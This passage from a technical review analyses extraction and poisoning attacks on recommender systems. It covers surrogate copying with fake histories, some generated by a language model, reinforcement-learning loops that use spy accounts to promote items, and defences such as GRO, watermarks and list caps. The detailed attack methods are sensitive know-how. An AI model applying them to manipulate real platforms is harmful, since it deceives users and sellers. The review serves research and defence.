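| Ta-feng | BPR | 0.472 | 0.485 | 0.514 | 0.514 |
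| Ta-feng | NCF | 0.653 | 0.752 | 0.655 | 0.769 |
| Ta-feng | LMF | 0.454 | 0.799 | 0.549 | 0.804 |

The lists added almost nothing on MovieLens but a great deal for two of the three victims on Ta-feng. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MovieLens users have so many recorded ratings that the attacker learns little more from the lists. The MovieLens figures are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/1,500, as they would be if they came from 30 lists of 50 items, so the rise from 0.499 to 0.511 may amount to 18 of the 1,500 places.

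On a SASRec victim, real data helped extraction more than a large number of queries. Yue and colleagues' extraction reached an agreement of 0.05 with five times as many queries as Zhu and colleagues' attack, and 0.51 with 30 times as many. A surrogate trained on 10% of the real data, with no queries, reached 0.57. Zhu and colleagues measure only agreement and don't test profile pollution or poisoning.

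### Few-shot extraction: real data as a guide

The attacker in Zhang and Liu (2024), *Few-Shot Model Extraction Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems*, also holds 10% of the data or less, but does not train the surrogate on it. The real data instead teaches two small networks to produce more realistic fake histories:

1. Cut each real history after every click, and get the victim's top-100 list for each piece.
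2. Check whether the user's actual next click is in that list.
3. Where it is, use the example to train a network that picks the item a real user would choose from a list.
4. Train another network to predict whether the next click will come from the list or from elsewhere in the catalogue.
5. Build fake histories one click at a time, with the two networks making the choices.

Zhang and Liu also add a term to the ranking loss that corrects the surrogate when it ranks items too high or too low. The added term makes little difference. For NARM on MovieLens-1M, agreement@10 rose from 0.749 to 0.752.

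The victim models are NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec, each extracted using 5,000 fake histories. On MovieLens-1M and Steam, the method reached an average agreement@10 of 0.707, compared with 0.679 for Yue and colleagues' self-generated histories. On Beauty it reached 0.514, compared with 0.352.

The real data may not be the cause of that larger gain. An attacker with 1% of the data did nearly as well as one with 10%. On Beauty, the network that picks items from lists scored only 0.53 to 0.56, where 0.5 is random guessing if the score is an AUC, as its label suggests. The network that decides when to leave the list scored 0.70 to 0.81. The gain could therefore come mostly from adding catalogue items that the victim would not have recommended, which an attacker can do without real data. Testing a simple mixture of self-generated and random clicks would settle this, but Zhang and Liu do not do so.

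The budget of 5,000 also excludes the lists needed to train the two networks. Steam has about 4.2 million interactions, so cutting a tenth of the histories after every click, and requesting one list per cut, takes about 420,000 lists. The 5,000 fake histories need at most 250,000 lists.

It is not obvious how an attacker would get the data. Zhang and Liu mention social engineering and unauthorized access to databases but set the question aside. *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has the data. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Chen, 2024) points out that someone who finds a customer through an Amazon review still can't see what else that customer bought. An attacker who had a tenth of the interactions could skip the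 queries and train a surrogate directly on those interactions, as Zhao, Zheng and colleagues did for DDSP.

Zhang and Liu test neither pollution nor poisoning, so the extra agreement has no known value to someone who wants to promote an item.

### LLM4MEA: a language model plays the user

Zhao, Sun and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to choose from each list instead of choosing at random. The attacker needs no interaction data, only the items' titles and other public details.

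The program sends the current history to the victim, shuffles the 100 items that come back, and asks the language model to choose one as if it were a user with given preferences. The shuffling matters because the language model picked from the top 30 places in the list about 70% of the time, even when the items were random. To keep the request short, the program includes only the first and last few items of a long history. Once the history is long enough, the language model writes a summary of the simulated user's tastes, which the program includes in every later request.

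Zhao, Sun and colleagues then add enough random histories to cover an expected 90% of the catalogue. Covering 90% of n items takes about 2.3n random draws, so the 54,542 Beauty products need about 125,000 draws, or 2,500 histories of 50 items. If the random histories count towards the total of 5,000, half of the Beauty data does not come from the language model.

The following averages cover NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec on Beauty, Steam and video-game reviews. The surrogate is always the same type of model as the victim.

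| Source of the histories | Average agreement@10 |
|---|---|
| Self-generated, random choice from each list | 0.565 |
| Language model's choices, no random histories | 0.595 |
| Random items only | 0.627 |
| Language model's choices plus random histories | 0.697 |
| A sample of the victim's real training data | 0.714 |

The full method comes close to what real histories achieve. But the language model's choices added only 0.03 to the older method's result, while the random histories added another 0.10. As with few-shot extraction, a test of self-generated histories plus random ones is missing. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with each of three smaller open models lowered agreement on Beauty only from 0.639 to between 0.603 and 0.634, which also suggests that the quality of the role-playing matters little.

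Zhao, Sun and colleagues report an improvement of 37.74% over self-generated histories. The averages in their table give only 23%. The reported figure is higher because it gives great weight to two Beauty results that had very low baselines. Their method did worse than random histories when the victim was BERT4Rec on Beauty or on games.

Giving the attacker short histories from a few real users raised the older method's average from 0.565 to 0.651 but left the language-model method at 0.695, so real data and the language model seem to be substitutes.

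Generating the Beauty histories for a NARM victim with the language model cost $7.69 when the model chose five items from each list and about $38 when it chose one. Choosing five at a time also takes fewer lists to build the histories. The cost and the number of lists matter only if the copy is useful, and Zhao, Sun and colleagues do not test pollution or poisoning with it.

### Values for the places in a list

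The 2026 framework of Zhang, Li and colleagues keeps the self-generated histories and changes how the surrogate learns from the lists. It gives the item in place j the value v(j) = α^(j−1), with α = 0.97, and turns these values into shares that add up to 1:

p(j) = exp(v(j)/τ) / Σ over places t of exp(v(t)/τ)

With a temperature τ of 0.5 and a list of 100 items, the top item gets a share of about 3.3% and the last about 0.5%. The surrogate is then trained both to match these shares and to minimise the ranking loss of Yue and colleagues.

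Zhang, Li and colleagues justify the curve on the psychological grounds that attention falls off quickly down a list. They illustrate it with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a list of three, but their own settings would give 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. Agreement improved as α rose from 0.7 to 0.97, so a flatter curve worked better. They read this as support for the psychological explanation, but it is evidence against it. A steep curve gives nearly equal values to everything below about the tenth place, which discards most of the order in the victim's lists.

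Agreement@10, averaged over the same three models on MovieLens-1M, Steam and Beauty, was 0.627, compared with 0.574 for Yue and colleagues' extraction and 0.595 for a later method with a different loss. The paper does not state how many histories were submitted.

This is the only attack in the group that includes profile pollution. The new loss raised the pollution score from 0.817 to 0.837 on MovieLens-1M with BERT4Rec. A second change, giving preference to items that real users often combine with the target, raised it only to 0.819 when used alone. Finding such items also requires historical logs, although the attacker is supposed to have no training data.

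Zhang, Li and colleagues sometimes call the pollution "poisoning". In their setup they list 60, 3,345 and 402 poisoned users for the three datasets, but they report no results after retraining on those users.

| Attack | Fake histories | Agreement@10, earlier method → new | Profile pollution | Poisoning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Liu | 5,000 | 0.570 → 0.643 | not tested | not tested |
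| Zhao, Sun and colleagues | 5,000 | 0.565 → 0.697 | not tested | not tested |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | not stated | 0.574 → 0.627 | tested | not tested |

In every row, the earlier method is the one by Yue and colleagues. The second row uses video-game reviews while the others use MovieLens, so the gains are only roughly comparable in size.

### GRO: a victim trained to mislead its copies

Zhang and Chen try to make extraction fail by changing how the victim is trained. Their defence, Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO), trains the victim together with a *student*, a model of the same type that stands in for the attacker's surrogate. The student learns from the victim's lists using the ranking loss of Yue and colleagues, and the victim learns to produce lists that make the student's loss large.

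A list is a set of whole positions, so it has no gradient. GRO therefore writes it as a *swap matrix* A, with a row for each place in the list and a column for each item. A(i,j) is 1 if item j is in place i, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying A by the student's scores S for all items gives the student's scores in the victim's order, s(i) = Σ A(i,j)·S(j). The student's loss L depends on these, so

∂L/∂A(i,j) = (∂L/∂s(i)) · S(j)

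A large positive value means that putting item j in place i would raise the student's loss. For each place, GRO takes the item with the largest value and enters it in a second matrix, A′. The victim then pays a *swap loss*:

(1/k) · Σ over places i of max(0, score of the item in A − score of the item in A′ + margin)

Both scores come from the victim model. If it gives the listed item 2.0 and the misleading item 1.4, and the margin is 0.5, that position in the list adds 2.0 − 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.1 to the loss. Training brings the two scores closer together or reverses their order. A weight λ balances this term against the victim's ordinary loss.

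The gradient formula implies that each list has at most two misleading items, ties aside. Within a row, the gradient is the student's scores multiplied by a single number, so the largest value always belongs to the item that the student scores highest or lowest. In first place, the misleading item is always the lowest-scored one, because a higher score there can only reduce the student's loss. On its own, the swap loss would therefore put the student's lowest-scored item at the top of a real customer's list, and only the victim's ordinary loss counteracts this. Zhang and Chen do not discuss these consequences.

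That makes λ hard to choose. Zhang and Chen tried values from 0.001 to 1 and found that the best one differed between datasets, with no clear pattern. They also give two different best values for Steam, 0.001 and 0.01.

The tests ran BERT4Rec and NARM surrogates against a BERT4Rec victim protected by GRO, usually with 3,000 histories. The comparison defences shuffled or reversed the victim's top-100 list. On the two MovieLens datasets, GRO hurt the copy most and the victim's own recommendations least of the three. On Steam, GRO reduced the victim's quality slightly more than the simpler defences did, but with those the copy recommended as well as the victim or better. Reversing the list worked on MovieLens-1M with 1,000 histories but failed with 5,000, so a defence that works in a small test may fail against an attacker who uses more histories.

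Zhang and Chen show these results as charts and score each copy by how well it predicts real users' next clicks, but they do not report its agreement with the victim. A copy that recommends badly probably agrees poorly with a victim that recommends well, but how poorly is unknown. Their attacker always uses the same loss as the student, so the tests don't show whether GRO would mislead a surrogate trained with the 2026 loss. They did not test pollution or poisoning either. GRO would not affect a surrogate trained on public interaction data, because the attacker never reads the victim's lists.

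### Watermarks help to prove copying

Some platforms may care more about detecting stolen copies of their models. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents GREW, which uses a secret key to mark part of the catalogue as "green" for each request. It adds a small bonus to the scores of green items already near the top of the ranking, and reduces the bonus when the model strongly prefers certain items. A single list looks normal, but over thousands of lists green items appear too often. Only the owner, with the key, can recompute which items were green and so check whether a suspect model has inherited the bias.

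Recommendation quality mostly fell only slightly. On MovieLens-1M, the share of users whose actual next film was in the top ten fell from 20.30% to 20.25% for BERT4Rec, and from 27.56% to 26.29% for NARM. The bias also carried over to the extracted copy, while an older watermark, which makes the model memorize a strange sequence of items, usually did not.

Zhou and colleagues claim ownership of a model when its green share is more than four standard errors above the share expected by chance, which was 33% in one test. But an unwatermarked SASRec model had a green share of 33.9% over 120,800 places. That is 6.9 standard errors above chance by their published formula, so they would wrongly claim ownership of it. Their very high scores for watermarked models, such as 114 for BERT4Rec, come from comparing each model with itself before watermarking, which a platform can't do for a competitor's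 model. The two extracted copies scored 5.1 and 6.5, both below the unwatermarked SASRec model's 6.9.

Zhou and colleagues also present GREW as an active defence, because it reduced the copy's agreement@10 from 0.498 to 0.419 for BERT4Rec and from 0.424 to 0.326 for SASRec. They did not test whether the weaker copies were worse for designing fake users. The watermark cannot provide evidence of theft against a poisoner, who keeps the surrogate private so that nobody else can test it, and the fake accounts carry no trace that the test could detect.

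### Shorter lists and slower queries

Limiting what outsiders can see is simpler than retraining the victim model. For example, shortening the recommendation list from 100 items to 10 leaves the attacker's ranking loss with nine pairs of neighbouring items to compare instead of 99.

Several researchers have measured how list length affects copying. Zhao, Sun and colleagues varied the length from 10 to 200 for a NARM victim on Beauty, and agreement rose with length. They recommend capping it, since few people browse that far down a list. Zhang and Liu found that longer lists helped only modestly and that extraction still worked at 50. Zhu and colleagues also saw agreement rise between 10 and 100, but they measured it over the whole list, so a longer list changes the measure as well as the information the attacker gets. None of them measured how a cap affects poisoning.

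Two groups tried corrupting the lists. Zhao, Sun and colleagues replaced 10% of each list with random items, which lowered their own copy's agreement with the victim from 0.639 to 0.448. Yue and colleagues' method, which was already doing badly on that dataset, stayed at 0.32. Zhu and colleagues replaced 5 to 25 of 50 items with popular ones, which lowered both agreement and the quality of the victim's recommendations. Agreement fell even for surrogates that had never used the lists. Part of the drop therefore doesn't mean the attacker learned less, because no copy can match items that the victim picks at random.

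These papers vary the total number of histories, but none simulates a cap on requests per account or per day. Suppose a site allowed each account 200 lists a day and let it start new histories freely. The 402 fake accounts that Yue and colleagues used to poison Beauty could read 250,000 lists in just over three days, while the 60 accounts they used on MovieLens-1M would need 83 days to read a million. Such a cap would protect a small service with long histories far better than a large shop, where an attacker already has to register hundreds of accounts. Attackers may also adapt, since Zhou and colleagues cite their own 2025 extraction attack, which controls both the number and the frequency of its queries.

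## PoisonRec, CopyAttack and KGAttack: recommendation lists as a score for each attempt

An extraction attack reads a victim's lists to build a copy of it. An attacker can also use the lists as a score: register a few fake users, check whether the target item has started to appear, and use the answer to improve the next ones. This takes no copy of the victim and, in principle, none of the platform's data. The attack is a loop:

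1. Register spy users.
2. Generate a few fake profiles and register them.
3. Once the recommender has taken them into account, read the spy users' lists.
4. Calculate the share of those lists that contain the target.
5. Adjust the way of generating profiles to favour whatever came before a high score, and return to step 2 until the accounts run out.

### Learning from a score

The usual tool for the last step is reinforcement learning. A *policy* is a program that makes choices at random, with probabilities it can adjust. Here it chooses which item a fake user clicks next. After each attempt it receives a number, the *reward*. If the reward is better than expected, the policy becomes more likely to make the same choices again. Suppose a policy picks a thriller or a comedy as filler with equal probability and usually earns a reward of 0.04. If an attempt with the thriller earns 0.10, the policy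 might raise the thriller's probability to 0.55. Unlike RevAdv's search, this needs no gradient through the recommender, so the attacker doesn't have to know how the recommender works.

KGAttack, the method of Chen and colleagues, gives this reward after click number t of a fake profile with T clicks:

r(t) = (1/S) · Σ over spy users s of hit(s), if t is the last click

r(t) = 0, after every earlier click

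S is the number of spy users, and hit(s) is 1 if the target is in the top k of spy user s's list and 0 otherwise. If the target appears in 7 of 50 lists, the reward is 0.14.

KGAttack registers three fake users before each reading of the recommendation lists and gives all three the same reward. On film data each user has 16 clicks, so one reward covers about 48 choices. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the reward to expect from a partly built profile, and the policy learns from the difference between that estimate and the actual reward. The training method also limits how much a single reading can change the policy's probabilities.

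### PoisonRec

*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) builds fake histories this way, click by click. Chen and colleagues call it the first black-box attack on recommenders. A policy that chooses directly from a whole catalogue learns slowly, so *PoisonRec* arranges the items in a binary tree, and the policy reaches an item through a series of two-way choices. For a catalogue of 3,532 films, 12 choices are enough.

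*Adversarial Attacks for Black-box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) cites PoisonRec for a different kind of feedback, the number of page views on the target items. Sellers can often see the traffic to their own products, and page views reflect all visitors rather than a few dozen spy accounts. But views also come from searches and advertising, and the daily views of an item that averages 100 will vary by about ten by chance.

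Researchers disagree about whether a PoisonRec attacker needs the target's data. In their survey *Towards Robust Recommendation*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) mark the data as required, while Chen and colleagues describe PoisonRec as relying purely on queries.

Two groups have compared attacks of this type with attacks that use no feedback. Both use the same kind of lenient test as Yue and colleagues, on which a random ordering would score an HR@20 of about 20%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, PoisonRec with 75 fake users reached 61.0% on MovieLens-1M, 93.0% on Book-Crossing (book ratings) and 44.2% on Last.FM. Fake users who clicked the target and random fillers, without using feedback, reached 46.4%, 70.6% and 24.2%.

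In the 2021 paper, a baseline modelled on PoisonRec did much worse with 30 fake users. It raised the hit ratio from 3.8% to 4.9% on ML10M, a larger MovieLens dataset. Copying randomly chosen real profiles that contained the target film, again without feedback, reached a hit ratio of 17.7%. The datasets, budgets and implementations all differ, so it is hard to say which result is closer to what PoisonRec can do.

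### Copying real people's histories

Policies that pick items one at a time can produce histories that no real person would have. Fan and colleagues' CopyAttack copies whole histories from another platform with a similar catalogue. In one experiment, the victim model trains on ML10M and the attacker copies users from Flixster, another film site, which shares 5,815 films with ML10M. In the other, the victim model trains on the larger ML20M and the attacker copies users from Netflix.

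The attacker must have full profiles from the second platform, which limits who could carry out the attack. The 2021 paper gives the example of one shopping site using its own customers' histories to attack a competitor.

CopyAttack first rules out every profile that lacks the target item. To avoid choosing among all the users at once, it sorts them into a tree that groups similar users, with a small policy network at each branching point. For Flixster's 93,702 users, the tree has three layers, so the policy makes three choices, each among about 46 branches.

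Another policy trims the chosen profile to a window around the target, keeping between 10% and 100% of the history in steps of 10%. For a history of ten films with the target in fifth place, keeping 50% leaves films three to seven. Trimming saves clicks and removes films that have little to do with the target, while the remaining films stay in the order the person watched them.

The victim in the main tests is PinSage, a graph model used in industry. The attacker has 50 spy users and 30 fake ones, and reads the spy users' lists after every three injections, for a total of ten readings and 500 lists. The targets are films with fewer than ten interactions. HR@20 rose from 3.8% to 26.0% on ML10M and from 4.6% to 27.0% on ML20M. These gains are large, but the final rates are only slightly above what a random ordering would give.

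Thirty accounts are 0.16% of the users in ML10M, but after trimming, the copied profiles average 695 films each, compared with 23 for the average user in the victim's data. The copies are long because people who have rated an obscure film have often rated hundreds of others. The 30 accounts therefore add about 21,000 clicks, nearly 5% of all interactions on the platform. An account that copies real behaviour can still be conspicuous if the person it copies is unusually active.

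### Narrowing the choice with public facts

Instead of a second platform, KGAttack uses a *knowledge graph* built from public facts such as "James Cameron directed Avatar". The graph's nodes are items and the things connected to them, so two films by the same director are two steps apart. Chen and colleagues argue that people who like one are likely to be interested in the other.

Each fake profile starts with the target and grows as follows:

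1. Choose an *anchor*, which is either the target or another item already in the profile.
2. Collect a pool of items within two steps of the anchor in the graph.
3. Let the policy pick one item from the pool and add it to the profile.
4. Repeat until the profile is full.

The pool has 200 items for MovieLens-1M and 50 for Book-Crossing, which lists 306,776 books. Because the policy chooses from a short list of related items, it is unlikely to waste its few attempts on irrelevant ones. However, it can't choose most of the books in Book-Crossing, because only 14,114 of them are in the graph.

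The budget is 75 fake users with up to 16 clicks each, plus 50 spy users. The attack reads the spy users' lists after every three injections, so the policy learns from 25 rewards calculated from 1,250 lists. That is few queries compared with Yue and colleagues' extraction, which can take up to a million lists. The accounts are harder to supply, since on Last.FM, which has 1,874 users, the 125 accounts equal almost 7% of the user base.

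The table gives HR@20 in percent on PinSage. The targets are items with fewer than ten interactions.

| Attack | Feedback | MovieLens-1M | Book-Crossing | Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0 | 19.1 | 19.3 |
| Target and random items | no | 46.4 | 70.6 | 24.2 |
| Target and random related items | no | 39.8 | 86.2 | 28.2 |
| PoisonRec | yes | 61.0 | 93.0 | 44.2 |
| KGAttack, target always the anchor | yes | 55.4 | 94.0 | 44.2 |
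| KGAttack | yes | 67.2 | 93.4 | 45.2 |

Crude fake users work well here because PinSage builds an item's vector from the users who clicked it, and 75 fake users far outnumber the real users who clicked an obscure item.

KGAttack has a noticeable lead over PoisonRec only on MovieLens-1M, and even that six-point lead is uncertain. Its hit ratio there was 67.2% when Chen and colleagues collected items within two steps of the anchor, 51.4% with three steps and 60.8% with four. These differences are larger than the lead. A real attacker would use up accounts on each setting they tried.

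Nearly all the hit ratios after an attack are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be if each came from 500 outcomes. The described test has ten targets and 500 evaluation users, which should give 5,000 outcomes. Ten targets with the 50 spy users would give 500, and so would one target with 500 users. If Chen and colleagues used the spy users, they measured success on the same accounts that guided the policy, but the published numbers are not enough to tell whether they did. In either case, PoisonRec and KGAttack differ by five outcomes on Last.FM.

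### How much the feedback adds

A learned attack differs from a random one in more than its use of feedback, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of feedback. Two pairs of results in these papers come closer to doing so.

One baseline in KGAttack's experiments fills fake users' profiles with random items related to the target, while a variant of KGAttack learns a policy for choosing among such items. The learned variant's HR@20 was higher than the random baseline's by 15.6 points on MovieLens-1M, 7.8 on Book-Crossing and 16.0 on Last.FM. The random baseline, which uses no feedback, achieved 90% of the learned variant's gain over no attack on Book-Crossing, but little more than a third on Last.FM.

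For CopyAttack, I compare copying random profiles that contain the target with letting the policy choose among the same profiles, without trimming in either case. The 2021 paper adds a third pair of platforms, with Book-Crossing as the victim's data and Amazon as the source of the copied profiles. The table gives HR@20 in percent.

| Attack | Feedback | ML10M | ML20M | Book-Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
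| None | – | 3.8 | 4.6 | 17.8 |
| Random profiles with the target, untrimmed | no | 11.7 | 5.8 | 23.7 |
| Random profiles with the target, 70% kept | no | 17.7 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| Learned choice of profiles, untrimmed | yes | 8.6 | 6.6 | 27.4 |
| CopyAttack, learned choice and trimming | yes | 26.0 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Learning which people to copy made the attack worse on ML10M, barely better on ML20M and 3.7 points better on Book-Crossing. The large gains appeared only when the policy also learned how much of each history to keep. Random copying also improved a good deal with some trimming, so part of CopyAttack's advantage may come from finding a suitable history length.

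When Fan and colleagues let the policy choose from all profiles, including those without the target, and did not trim them, the hit ratio on ML10M was 3.8%, the same as with no attack. Ten readings were evidently too few for the policy to learn that a profile should contain the target, a rule that any attacker could write down in advance. Much of the work in CopyAttack and KGAttack goes into rules like this, which leave the policy fewer options to choose from when it learns from feedback.

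KGAttack's ablation of its item pool can't be relied on. The version without the pool has the same six published scores as a version of PoisonRec that restricts its choices with the graph. Two opposite designs are unlikely to agree to the last digit on three datasets, so one row was probably copied from the other.

None of these comparisons includes a control in which the same policy trains on scrambled rewards. A policy network may favour a few items even before it has learned anything, and concentrating clicks can by itself help an attack. The control would show how much of the gain depends on feedback from the lists.

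### When the score arrives

PinSage can take in fake users without retraining because its trained weights determine how to combine the vectors of neighbouring nodes. When new users click on an item, the model can use the same weights to compute a new vector for that item. In the main tests of CopyAttack and KGAttack, the researchers freeze the weights, and the recommendation lists reflect each batch of fake users immediately. Chen and colleagues call this an evasion attack, although the attacker adds fake users as in poisoning.

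The KGAttack paper also tests the attack on two models that do retrain, NeuMF and KGCN, and reports in a bar chart that it beat nearly all the baselines on both. The models were small and trained for only 5 to 20 passes through the data, so retraining took little computation, and the simulated attacker got feedback as soon as retraining finished.

On a real platform, the attacker would have to wait for the recommender to retrain before each reading. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) puts the time to retrain an online recommender once at a few hours to several days. At one reading a day, KGAttack's 25 readings would take almost a month and CopyAttack's ten a week and a half.

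The attacker also doesn't know when the platform retrains. If the attacker takes a reading too early, the score is still the old one, and the policy learns that good profiles had no effect. At the next reading, it credits their effect to a later batch. In their 2021 paper, Fan and colleagues call the loop infeasible in practice against a recommender that has to retrain, because the attacker would need to know its schedule. They suggest that platforms use the loop to test their own systems, and consider news sites a more suitable target because they need to react to clicks immediately.

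An attacker might find out the schedule by noting the days on which many spy users' lists change together. That seems feasible, but none of these experiments tried it.

### What the spy users would see

KGAttack's reward comes from the same lenient test as its final scores. A spy user's "top 20" is drawn from only about 101 items, which makes the reward far more informative than a real list. Suppose an attack moves a film from 1,800th to 350th place among the 3,532 films in MovieLens-1M. The film would still be missing from a real top-20 list, but only about 10 of the 100 random films in the test would rank above it, down from about 51. It would therefore enter the spy user's top 20, and the reward for that user would go from 0 to 1.

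On a real site the film would still be 330 places short of the top 20. The reward would stay at 0, as it would for any other attempt that made similar progress. For obscure targets, most early rewards would probably be zero, which gives the policy nothing to learn from. Spy users who can scroll through longer lists would reduce the problem.

A hit ratio measured on 50 spy users is also coarse, because it can only change in steps of 2 percentage points. In the SharpAP experiments, which ranked all films, RevAdv's 60 fake users raised LightGCN's hit ratio from 4.17% to 4.91%. At those rates, a target would appear on average in 2.1 of the 50 spy users' lists before the attack and 2.5 after it. If each batch of three fake users contributed equally, the attacker would need about 2,700 spy users for one batch to change one list, on a platform with 6,014 real users. Random variation between training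 runs would make the measurement even less precise.

Spy users have to resemble the people the attacker wants to reach. Chen and colleagues draw theirs from the real users in the dataset, so the spies are a fair sample of the population. An outsider would have to invent 50 histories without knowing what typical users click on, and would learn only how the attack affects people whose tastes match the invented histories.

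The reward has another weakness that better spies wouldn't fix. KGAttack's formula uses the current hit ratio, which reflects all the fake users registered so far. If the ratio is 0.30 after ten batches and a useless eleventh batch doesn't change it, the eleventh batch gets a reward of 0.30, while a very good first batch that raised the ratio from 0 to 0.10 got only 0.10. The critic's input is only the profile under construction, so it can't correct for this. Rewarding the change since the last reading would measure each batch's contribution better, but noise would matter more.

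Account removal would distort the score too. If a platform deletes 20 of 60 fake accounts between two readings, the hit ratio falls and the policy learns to avoid the profiles it tried that day, even if they were the best so far. If each new account has a 20% chance of being removed, all three accounts in a batch survive only about half the time. Losing spy users does less harm at first, since the attacker can see which ones are gone, but each loss makes the readings coarser. None of the three papers tested its attack with removals.

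### Learning from a simulator instead

LOKI, the method of Zhang, Li and colleagues, avoids these problems by taking its reward from models on the attacker's own computer. The attacker has every user's full activity history, trains several recommenders on it and combines their rankings into a *simulator* of the victim. The policy picks groups of similar items instead of single items, and the program then draws items at random from those groups.

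Retraining the simulator for each attempt would still be slow, so LOKI estimates the result with an influence function. Fang and colleagues also used one, but to estimate the effect of removing a real example, while LOKI estimates the effect of adding a fake one. The reward is the average estimated change in the target items' scores for the target users.

Such estimates are reliable only for small changes. LOKI's attacker adds fake users equal to 3% of the real ones, each with 15 clicks. On Amazon beauty products, that means 671 accounts and about 10,000 clicks, equal to 7% of the 146,031 real interactions, which probably makes the estimates rough.

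The victim models are BPR and FPMC, a sequential model that predicts the next purchase from the previous one and the user's general taste. LOKI targets only 20 users and 20 items. Against FPMC, 5.5% of these users, or about one person, saw a target item in their top ten. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that LOKI's rate was on average more than eight times that of the best simple attack, so the simple attacks hardly reached anyone.

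They describe the victim as hidden from the attacker but build the simulator from "the aggregation of all the methods". If those methods include the victim's own type of model, the test is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems.

| Attack | Source of the reward | Fake users | Readings from the victim | Data the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyAttack | 50 spy users | 30 | 10 | full profiles from a similar platform |
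| KGAttack | 50 spy users | 75 | 25 | public facts about items |
| LOKI | local simulator | 671 | none | all interactions on the platform |

LOKI can run thousands of attempts without using any accounts, while CopyAttack and KGAttack must learn from the same accounts that carry out the attack. But LOKI needs data that most platforms keep private. An attacker without that data could train a simulator on the victim's recommendation lists, as Wang, Su and colleagues did for LOKI in 2025.

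The 2021 extension of CopyAttack, called CopyAttack+, combines the two sources. The attacker already has the second platform's data, so they train a simple matrix factorization model on it and test each copied profile there as well. The reward becomes

(hit ratio among the spy users) + λ · (hit ratio among all users of the local model)

The local model can provide feedback on tens of thousands of users at once, which partly makes up for the coarse feedback from 50 spy accounts. HR@20 rose from CopyAttack's 26.0% to 29.2% on ML10M, from 27.0% to 28.4% on ML20M and from 29.3% to 32.9% on Book-Crossing. Training the policy on the local model before training it on the victim gained less than one point on each dataset. These modest gains required no extra accounts.

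Some later attacks still use spy users. *Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses the spy users' recommendation lists to guide attacks that make recommendations worse for everyone on a social platform, where fake users also form links with real ones. In a preliminary test, ten fake users who clicked on unpopular items reduced the quality of recommendations, while ten who clicked on the most popular items could improve it.

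Several newer promotion attacks, including SharpAP, IndirectAD and DDSP, do not use feedback from the victim. Nobody seems to have published a test of the spy-user loop against a recommender that retrains on its own schedule and shows the spy users ordinary lists.
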